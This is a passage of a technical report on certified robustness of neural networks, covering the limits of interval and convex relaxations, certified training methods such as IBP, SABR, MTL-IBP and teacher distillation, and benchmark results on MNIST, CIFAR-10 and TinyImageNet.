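A network with two ramps comes closer to the limit. The first ramp rises between −1.1 and −0.9, the second rises between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is −1 plus twice the first ramp minus twice the second. For every ε up to 0.9, both ramps are constant on each ball, and IBP is exact.

At ε = 0.95, the ball around 0 overlaps both slopes. IBP gives the ranges [0.75, 1] and [0, 0.25] for the two ramps, and hence [0, 1] for the output, whose true minimum is 0.5. Because the lower bound reaches zero only at this radius, IBP certifies the network at all three points for every ε below 0.95. Narrowing the ramps to a tenth of their width raises the limit to 0.995. Any radius below 1 can be certified with narrow enough ramps, but no single choice of ramps works for every radius below 1.

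The existence theorem of Baader and colleagues gives guarantees of the same form. For each tolerance δ chosen in advance, it provides a network. The target 1 − |x| has minimum 1 − ε on [−ε, ε], so the network's IBP lower bound there is at least 1 − ε − δ, which is positive for every ε below 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the network has certificates at x = 0 for every radius below 0.99.

The three-point theorem reverses this order by fixing the network first and then letting the radius ε grow towards 1. Any continuous classifier that is correct on all the balls must pass through zero at −1 and 1, so its margin on the ball around 0 shrinks to zero as ε approaches 1. The margin eventually falls below any positive tolerance the network achieves. The existence theorem guarantees a certificate only where the margin is larger than the tolerance, so both theorems are true.

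### Does the three-point theorem explain the accuracy gap?

Mirman and colleagues describe their negative result as "explaining the provable training gap". The gap they mean is between the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was roughly 60 per cent at the time, and the best standard accuracy, which was above 95 per cent.

The theorem doesn't support this explanation, because benchmarks fix ε in advance, well below the radius at which the balls touch. By Yang and colleagues' measurements, 8/255 is about 30 per cent of that radius on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds of it on SVHN. The impossibility applies only when one network has to cover all radii up to the one at which the balls touch. At 8/255, the lookup table of bumps has IBP certificates on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table is useless on new images, but the three-point theorem doesn't cover those.

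Mirman and colleagues also report an observation that counts against their explanation. Their theorem doesn't extend to activation functions that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value. With that activation, 1 − |x| needs only one neuron, and IBP returns its exact range. But in their preliminary experiments, switching to the absolute value made networks no easier to train or to prove robust, though it should have helped if difficulty with functions like 1 − |x| were the main cause of the gap. They suspect that a more general theorem explains this. They give no details of the experiments, so the result is only weak evidence.

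The theorem shows that IBP is loose somewhere near every point where a function of one variable switches between rising and falling. An image classifier's scores rise and fall many times, so some looseness is unavoidable. The amount depends on the network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee enough looseness to matter at a benchmark's ε.

The abstract of the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), presents only the general theorem, which it describes as showing that IBP can't be precise everywhere for a function that isn't invertible, meaning one that sends different inputs to the same output. This description is closer to what the proof shows. But the abstract also states that IBP can't prove robust classification on some simple datasets, which is true only if the network must cover every radius.

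The lookup table can reach 100 per cent certified robustness on well-separated data with IBP certificates, so the theorem does not rule out perfect certified robustness with IBP. The appliedAI summary *boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* overstates the result when it cites the theorem as proof that IBP "cannot achieve perfect certified robustness". It contrasts IBP with l infinity distance nets, which can also reach 100 per cent on such data, using one neuron per example.

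### Relaxations that treat one neuron at a time

Tighter relaxations avoid some of IBP's errors by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of two numbers. Suppose the input v of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU then lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is

u(v − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU's graph also lies on or above the lines 0 and v. The triangle relaxation uses these two lines and the upper line, which together enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph. DeepPoly, also known as CROWN, requires less computation and uses the upper line and only one of the lower ones. Both are single-neuron relaxations because they enclose each ReLU separately, and no single-neuron relaxation is tighter than the triangle.

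The triangle relaxation overcomes the three-point impossibility, and it does so with the simplest network. On [−ε, ε], the upper lines for the two neurons of 1 − |x| are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (ε − x)/2.

When we add them, x cancels and leaves ε, so the output is at least 1 − ε, and this bound is exact. IBP couldn't use this cancellation because its bounds are numbers that don't contain x. DeepPoly has the same upper line and gives the same lower bound.

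Baader and colleagues (2023) worked out which functions each relaxation can analyse precisely, meaning that the bounds equal the function's true smallest and largest values on every box. For functions of one input, IBP can be precise only if the function never falls or never rises. Every piecewise linear function of this kind can be written as a network of ramps that IBP analyses precisely. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also precisely analyse every piecewise linear function that is convex (curving upwards throughout, like |x|) or concave (curving downwards, like 1 − |x|). The paper leaves open whether they can do so for functions that both rise and fall and are neither convex nor concave.

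The triangle relaxation is exact for many more networks than DeepPoly is. For example, a network can compute a convex function with 20 kinks and a flat piece at the bottom by using one ReLU for each kink and adding a straight line. Each ReLU can face left or right, with the line adjusted to match, so 2²⁰ (about a million) such networks compute the same function. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. If DeepPoly always uses 0 as its lower line, it is exact only for the network in which every ReLU faces away from the flat piece.

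With two inputs, every single-neuron relaxation fails on a very simple function, the maximum of x and y. One ReLU is enough to compute it:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both range over [0, 1], then x − y ranges over [−1, 1], and the upper line gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. The output, y + ReLU(x − y), is then at most (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1, which can be found without relaxation because max(x, y) is largest where both inputs are largest.

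Baader and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either stays in one mode or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within this neighbourhood, they replace the network, layer by layer, with a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y), and show that no replacement loosens the triangle bounds. The only function of this form that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y). Its bounds are too high on a square centred on the diagonal, so the original network's bounds must be at least as loose there.

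They conclude that single-neuron relaxations severely limit what networks can express once there are several inputs. This is true if the analysis must be exact, but the error can be small. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y), and on a square of side s whose diagonal lies on x = y, its upper bound overshoots the true maximum by only s/2. The proof shows that the error is nonzero on some small square, not that it must be large. For any δ > 0, the existence theorem also gives another network that approximates max(x, y) and whose bounds, even under IBP, are within δ of the true minimum and maximum on every box.

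### Relaxations that treat several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs of a layer jointly. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation takes the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and outputs the layer can have. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives exact bounds on every box, because the output is a weighted sum of the layer's values and taking the convex hull never changes the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum.

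A network with one hidden layer can represent any piecewise linear function of one input, and a whole-layer relaxation can analyse that network exactly. The relaxation is also exact for max(x, y), written as y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square it includes the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which involves y as well as the ReLU's input, and adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) ≤ 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs by comparing them one after another. For their network, the relaxation needs to bound only one ReLU per layer jointly with the layer's inputs.

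With more layers, even the whole-layer relaxation can fail. Mao and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the first hidden layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the pair (h₁, h₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), turns, and continues to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

2|h₁ − 1| + 2|h₂ − 1/2|.

This is at least 1 everywhere on the path. But the convex hull of the path also contains the point (1, 1/2), halfway between the path's ends, where the output is 0. A layer-by-layer relaxation can't exclude this point because it has no constraint that links x directly to the later layers. Its lower bound is therefore 0 or less. Multiplying the output by a large number makes the error as large as we like.

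Relaxations that cover several layers at once have the same weakness. Suppose a relaxation always treats 90 per cent of a network's layers jointly. We can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the two parts of the example, until no group of that size contains layers from both parts. The relaxation then loses the connection between the parts, and the error returns. This works for every share below 100 per cent. Mao and colleagues call the result a universal convex barrier, and extend it to the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. No such relaxation is therefore a complete verifier on its own. A given function may still have networks that are easy to analyse, because the proof only shows that for each relaxation we can build a network on which it fails.

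Mao and colleagues also prove that for any ReLU network f and any one convex input region with flat sides, such as a box, another network agrees with f on the region and has exact bounds under the whole-layer relaxation. They build it by adding a few neurons that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum over the region. Finding those two numbers already solves the verification problem, and they acknowledge that the method isn't practical.

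They present this as a contrast with single-neuron relaxations, which can't handle max(x, y). The two results set different tasks, however. The impossibility for max(x, y) concerns networks that must be exact on every box, whereas the clipped network has to be exact only on one region chosen beforehand. For a single box, clipping with two nested ReLUs makes even IBP exact. On the unit square, with h = y + ReLU(x − y), the network

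1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(h))

still computes max(x, y). IBP gives [0, 2] for h, [−1, 1] for 1 − ReLU(h), and [0, 1] for the output, which is the true range. The evidence for a real advantage of multi-neuron relaxations is therefore max(x, y) itself, which they can analyse exactly on every box.

The next table lists the results for continuous piecewise linear functions, the only functions a ReLU network can compute exactly. The last column gives the existence theorem for comparison.

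| Relaxation | Exact on every box, one input | Exact on every box, several inputs | Within any δ > 0 on every box |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | functions that never turn | impossible for max(x, y) | always possible |
| DeepPoly and triangle | functions that never turn, convex and concave ones; others open | impossible for max(x, y) | always possible |
| Whole-layer multi-neuron | all | possible for the maximum of any number of inputs; neither paper settles the general case | always possible |

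A certificate needs only the last column, as long as the classifier has a positive margin on the ball.

An exact relaxation can still save a complete verifier from splitting a problem into many cases. Mao and colleagues compare the two kinds of relaxation on a network that computes the maximum of d numbers. The verifier has to check 2^(d−1) cases with DeepPoly, or 512 for ten numbers, but only one with the whole-layer relaxation. They suggest using multi-neuron relaxations inside such verifiers for this reason, although finding the convex hull of a whole layer already takes a lot of computation for large networks.

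## How much robustness can certified training prove?

At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy of ReLU networks has risen from 32.04 per cent in 2018 to about 36 per cent in 2026. At 2/255 it is now about 65 per cent. These figures depend on which networks training can find. The known limits of interval proofs don't explain why the figures are so low, because those limits allow far better networks at both radii.

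### Bounding the worst loss from below and from above

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an image. For an image x whose correct class is t, the usual cross-entropy loss is

L(x) = ln(1 + Σ exp(n(x)ⱼ − n(x)ₜ)),

where the sum runs over every other class j. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the exponentials add up to less than 1. Every other score is then lower than the correct one, and the network classifies x correctly.

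Training for robustness aims to reduce the worst loss in the epsilon-ball around each image:

minimise over the weights: the average over all training images x of the largest L(x′) for x′ in the ball around x.

Finding the largest loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training has to work with an estimate. Adversarial training runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent, and takes the loss at the input x_adv that the attack finds. Certified training computes bounds on all the score differences and takes the loss that would result if every difference had its worst value at once. With IBP bounds, this gives

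L(x_adv) ≤ largest L(x′) in the ball ≤ L_IBP.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by these amounts:

| Where the lead is measured | Lead of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 2 | 0.13 |
| The input the attack finds | 1 | 0.31 |
| The true worst input in the ball | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| IBP's lower bound for the ball | −0.5 | 0.97 |

This network is robust on the ball, but IBP can't prove it. If training pushes L_IBP below 0.69, the image has a certificate, but lowering the attack's loss gives no such guarantee. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that an attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to make a small network misclassify at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an input that the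 network classified as a two.

### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues trained networks directly on L_IBP. Their program stores each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r. A layer with weight matrix W and biases b turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The bounds therefore take about as much computation as running the network twice.

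They also tightened the last step. Separate bounds on two scores can overlap even if one score is always larger, as with the earlier scores s + 1 and s. If the program subtracts one score's weights from the other's before applying the interval rules, s cancels and the difference is exactly 1.

The full training loss combines the ordinary loss with the interval loss:

κ · L(x) + (1 − κ) · L_IBP.

Using this loss at full strength from the start makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues introduced a schedule. They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, where the ball contains only the image and the two losses are equal. They then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ to 1/2. Setting the target above the ε used for testing gave networks that did better on new images.

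IBP bounds are very loose for most networks, but here training adjusts the weights to make the bounds tighter. Of two networks that compute the same function, such as n₁ and n₂ in the first section, the one with the tighter bounds has the lower loss. The method cut the share of MNIST test images without a certificate at ε = 0.3 from 19.32 to 8.05 per cent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it cut that share from 78.22 to 67.96 per cent, which corresponds to the 2018 certified accuracy of 32.04 per cent. That network's standard accuracy was 49.49 per cent. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had seven layers, 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights. On ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, a different network reached a certified accuracy of 6.13 per cent at 1/255. Giving the same answer for every image would score 0.1 per cent, because there are 1,000 classes.

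In 2021, Shi and colleagues made IBP training faster and more stable. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a software library and benchmark for certified training, describes their changes. Shi and colleagues scale the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, and add a penalty that controls how many neurons are active. They also place batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's inputs using averages over a batch of images, before every ReLU. All the methods below use these changes.

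CROWN-IBP uses tighter bounds than IBP. It first runs IBP to find the input range of every ReLU, which determines the straight lines CROWN uses to bound that ReLU. It then works backwards from the score differences to the pixels, so that terms can cancel as they did for 1 − |x|. Working backwards once per class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so a later version bounds the loss itself instead. The tighter bounds don't reliably produce better networks. In the tests of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than IBP at 2/255 (57.11 against 55.99 per cent) but lower at 8/255 (32.59 against 35.28 per cent). IBP gives a smoother loss that is easier to minimise, and most newer methods build on IBP.

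### Mixing an attack with interval bounds

Since L_IBP overestimates the worst loss and an attack underestimates it, several methods aim for a value in between.

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ball. An attack first finds an adversarial input. SABR then draws a box of radius λε around it, where λ is between 0 and 1, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the ball. For example, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, if the attack moves a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, the box covers values from 0.58 to 0.60, while IBP training would cover 0.4 to 0.6. The smaller box gives much tighter bounds but leaves out most of the ball, so a low SABR loss doesn't certify the image.

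TAPS uses IBP for the network's early layers and an attack for the later ones, so that IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · L(x_adv) + α · L_IBP.

MTL-IBP is adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. CC-IBP averages the score differences instead of the losses, before computing the loss. In the two-class example with α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.64. CC-IBP averages the score differences 1 and −0.5 to get 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.58. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.32, so it is no longer an upper bound on the true worst loss of 0.37.

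The best weight depends strongly on ε. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used α = 0.5 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. Even this small weight can have a large effect, because L_IBP has no upper limit. If IBP's lower bound for the lead is −100, L_IBP is about 100 and contributes about 0.4 to the total loss. For SABR, the paper likewise used boxes with a radius of 70 per cent of ε at 8/255 but only 1 per cent of ε at 2/255.

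In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied the weight of a similar loss from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. As the weight fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term was too weak to keep the network's robustness provable.

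### Certifying the finished network

IBP alone misses many of the images on which these networks are robust. Researchers therefore certify the finished network with a stronger verifier that uses branch and bound:

1. Try to prove robustness with quick bounds such as those of IBP and CROWN.
2. If this fails, run an attack. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the image has no certificate and the search ends.
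3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, and split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive.
4. Compute new bounds for each case. Set aside the cases that are now proven and split the others again.
5. Stop when all cases are proven, an adversarial example turns up or time runs out.

A single split corrects CROWN's loose bound for max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square. The output is y when the ReLU is inactive and x when it is active, and both are at most 1, the exact maximum.

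α,β-CROWN tunes two sets of numbers to tighten the bounds in every case. The α values set the slope of the line below each ReLU's graph, and the β values build in the condition that a split ReLU is active or inactive. (This α has nothing to do with the weight in MTL-IBP.) A ReLU needs no split if its input range lies entirely on one side of zero, so networks with tight bounds leave fewer cases to check.

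The gain from branching depends on ε. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists the published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with and without branching. Branching raised certified accuracy from 51.35 to 63.24 per cent at ε = 2/255, but only from 34.64 to 35.44 per cent at ε = 8/255.

Verification takes a lot of computing time. Research groups usually allow 600 to 1,000 seconds per image and count an image as uncertified if time runs out. De Palma's verification runs took less than 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but about 12 days for the shrunken ImageNet, and he notes that such verifiers are too slow to check each input in real time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, but the comparison between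 methods came out the same.

A strong verifier can't make up for the lack of certified training. De Palma ran branch and bound on the first 500 test images for networks trained only adversarially. The verifier certified 1.2 per cent of the images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, though it certified 17.4 per cent on TinyImageNet at 1/255.

### Learning from an empirically robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, but they are more accurate than certified ones and withstand attacks on more images. Two methods from 2026 use them as teachers in distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another. In both methods, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so any gains can't be due to a larger teacher.

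De Palma's method, CC-Dist, imitates the teacher's features, the values of the neurons just before the last layer. Let τᵢ be the teacher's value for feature i on the unaltered image. For the student, CC-Dist takes the feature's value at x_adv and its IBP interval over the ball, and moves each end of the interval towards the value at x_adv, using the same weight α as CC-IBP. If the resulting interval is [aᵢ, bᵢ], the method adds to the CC-IBP loss a multiple of

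Σ max((aᵢ − τᵢ)², (bᵢ − τᵢ)²).

This term is small only if all the student's features stay close to the teacher's, both under attack and in their interval bounds, with α setting how much the bounds count.

De Palma trained six networks per setting with CC-Dist and six with CC-IBP alone, without the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised average standard accuracy from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent and average certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89 to 35.05 per cent, was within the margin of error. On TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 41.31 to 43.86 per cent and certified accuracy from 26.45 to 27.61 per cent.

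AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's outputs and leaves the interval bounds alone. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at x_adv) + α · L_IBP,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives an image a 70 per cent chance of being a cat and 30 per cent of being a dog, the first term is smallest when the student gives the same probabilities under attack. The student's score for "cat" is then ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Ordinary adversarial training would keep pushing this lead towards infinity. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss easier to minimise.

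Distillation has to include attacked images. In a CIFAR-10 test without the interval term, a student trained to imitate its teacher only on unaltered images withstood a strong set of attacks at 2/255 on 30.72 per cent of the test images, compared with 72.41 per cent for the teacher. A student trained on attacked images to imitate the teacher's answers reached 73.62 per cent.

Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher, software and verifier. CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy in every comparison but lower certified accuracy, by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. However, they trained CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. De Palma's own CC-Dist network has a certified accuracy of 64.60 per cent at 2/255, about half a point below AD-CERT's 65.08 per cent.

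### Results on the standard benchmarks

The table lists standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. The first six rows come from Mao and colleagues, who tuned all six methods within one system. The last two rows come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
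| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
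| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | not tested | not tested | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

At small ε, mixing an attack into training makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by about 11 points in standard accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, their certified accuracies hardly differ. With the later improvements and careful tuning, IBP alone reaches 35.28 per cent at this radius, which accounts for most of the rise since 2018. The highest certified accuracy De Palma lists at 8/255 is 40.39 per cent, achieved by SortNet, a specialised architecture that limits how much any change to the input can affect the output.

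The next table compares AD-CERT with ordinary and adversarial training on the same seven-layer architecture, CNN7. The adversarial training method is EDAC, one of the strongest of its type. "Under attack" is the empirical robust accuracy against a strong set of attacks.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary, standard | EDAC, standard | EDAC, under attack | AD-CERT, standard | AD-CERT, under attack | AD-CERT, certified |
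|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.58 | 98.95 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.51 | 95.02 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 89.18 | 72.42 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.95 | 42.48 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.79 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

On MNIST, certified training lowers standard accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowers it by almost 38 points compared with ordinary training and 25 points compared with adversarial training. The gap to the best ordinary networks is larger, because CNN7 is a small network and the best ones had already passed 95 per cent by 2019.

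Better verifiers would barely change these results. AD-CERT's network at 8/255 is certified on 35.84 per cent of the images and withstands the attacks on 36.69 per cent, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 percentage points. A much higher certified accuracy would require training a more robust network.

The figures at 2/255 are also evidence against Zhang and Sun's estimate that no classifier can be robust on more than 67.49 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at this radius. EDAC withstood strong attacks on 72.42 per cent. Withstanding these attacks doesn't prove robustness, but the estimate can only be right if they missed adversarial examples for about one image in twenty.

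### How tuning and the choice of one result affect the ranking

Most papers report one network per method and setting, tuned by hand until it compares well with earlier results. Mao and colleagues showed how much this can distort comparisons. They corrected errors in how existing programs handled batch normalisation, then tuned all the methods systematically. IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from the published 52.85 per cent to 55.99 per cent. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 to 0.10 percentage points.

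Kaulen and colleagues object that Mao and colleagues still chose a single network for each method and setting, often favouring certified accuracy at the expense of standard accuracy. Hyperparameters such as α, κ and λ trade one for the other, so a method may appear better only because its network was tuned for a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network from that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

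To find the fronts, they automatically searched over all the settings at once, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. During the search, they scored each network with quick bounds and used branch and bound only for the most promising ones. The table shows the networks they picked from the fronts to compare with those of Mao and colleagues, again with standard accuracy first.

| Method after the search | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
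|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The search changes the ranking considerably. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues reported that MTL-IBP beat SABR on both standard and certified accuracy, but after the search the two are nearly equal. Over the whole front, SABR tends to do better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained almost nine points of standard accuracy and four of certified accuracy. At 8/255 every method contributes to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

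Kaulen and colleagues didn't include distillation methods such as AD-CERT in their search, but on TinyImageNet their MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy 2.5 points above AD-CERT's, with almost the same standard accuracy. One of their SABR networks beats AD-CERT on both measures, with 40.61 per cent standard and 28.86 per cent certified accuracy. Teachers do seem to help, since De Palma found gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when he changed nothing else. But on TinyImageNet, better tuning of older methods raised certified accuracy more than distillation did. A similar search for CC-Dist and AD-CERT might put them ahead again.

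Small differences in these tables mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and they disregard any smaller difference. By this rule, AD-CERT's 35.84 per cent at 8/255 is no better than well-tuned IBP's 35.35 per cent.

Most of the figures are also too high as estimates for new images, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, tuning on a fifth of the training images instead. This made every front worse at 2/255 and nearly every front worse at 8/255.

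## Why does certified training fall short of what the theorems allow?

The best ReLU networks are provably robust on about 36 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, while the existence theorem allows certificates for nearly all of them. Baader and colleagues attribute any such shortfall to a network that is too small or an optimiser that didn't work. Their argument takes the set of images as given, so it leaves out a third cause, poor generalisation. Training uses only the training images, and a network can be certified on all of them and still be useless on new ones, as a lookup table is.

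The loss used in certified training may also contribute to the shortfall. It rewards tight bounds as well as correct answers, and tight bounds may restrict what a network of a given size can compute. Researchers call this over-regularisation.

### Tighter relaxations, worse networks

The best evidence that the optimiser is responsible for the shortfall is a result that Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) investigated in detail in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used in training. Two of the five, hBox and DeepZ, have not yet appeared in this report. hBox treats a ReLU as IBP does if its input may have either sign, but otherwise tracks how the neuron depends on earlier layers. DeepZ encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines.

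Tightness here is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured for each relaxation at 100 radii on an ordinary MNIST network. The last two columns of the table show certified accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7 | 20.0 |
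| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2 | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation, IBP, produced the best networks. This result is called the paradox of certified training, and a short theorem suggests that the optimiser is the cause. On any network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best network for IBP therefore does at least as well when certified with hBox, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox. In practice, hBox scored 3 points lower than IBP on MNIST and 9 points lower on CIFAR-10. Both used the same architecture, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap. However, the theorem applies to a fixed set of images, so poorer generalisation to the test images could account for part of the gap.

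### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. A small example shows the discontinuity. Let a network compute ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1], where training adjusts w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and so is IBP's bound. For a ReLU with input v, CROWN uses whichever of the lower lines 0 and v leaves the smaller area. For w ≤ 0 it uses 0, and its bound of 1 is exact. For w > 0 it uses v, and its bound is w. As w rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the network has hardly changed. At w = 0.1, the gradient reflects only the bound's slow rise as w grows, not the jump back to 1 that lowering w by 0.1 would produce.

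Sensitivity measures how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. If we shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient, each output bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ, and the sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds consist of straight pieces. For a network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons per layer, it is up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and up to 60,000 for CROWN and DeepZ. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

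These two properties separate IBP from the rest but don't rank the others. CROWN-IBP has both defects, yet on CIFAR-10 it beat hBox and DeepZ, which have one each. A more controlled experiment loosened IBP on MNIST. One version widened every interval by ω at each end before each ReLU. The other versions widened the intervals by an amount that climbs from 0 to ω and then drops back. The drops create discontinuities, and a number F sets how many. The discontinuous versions are all about equally tight, and tighter than the continuous one. The table gives average certified accuracy over four runs.

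| Version | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuous | 82.0 | 80.0 | 73.4 |
| F = 1 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| F = 100 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| F = 300 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 24.9 |
| F = 1000 | 81.9 | 57.0 | 11.3 |

At ω = 2, a method that works without jumps scores only a trivial 11.3 per cent when they are added, so it has learned nothing. At ω = 0.5, even the largest number of jumps does little harm. Jumps can therefore ruin training, but the experiment doesn't show how much they harm it in CROWN.

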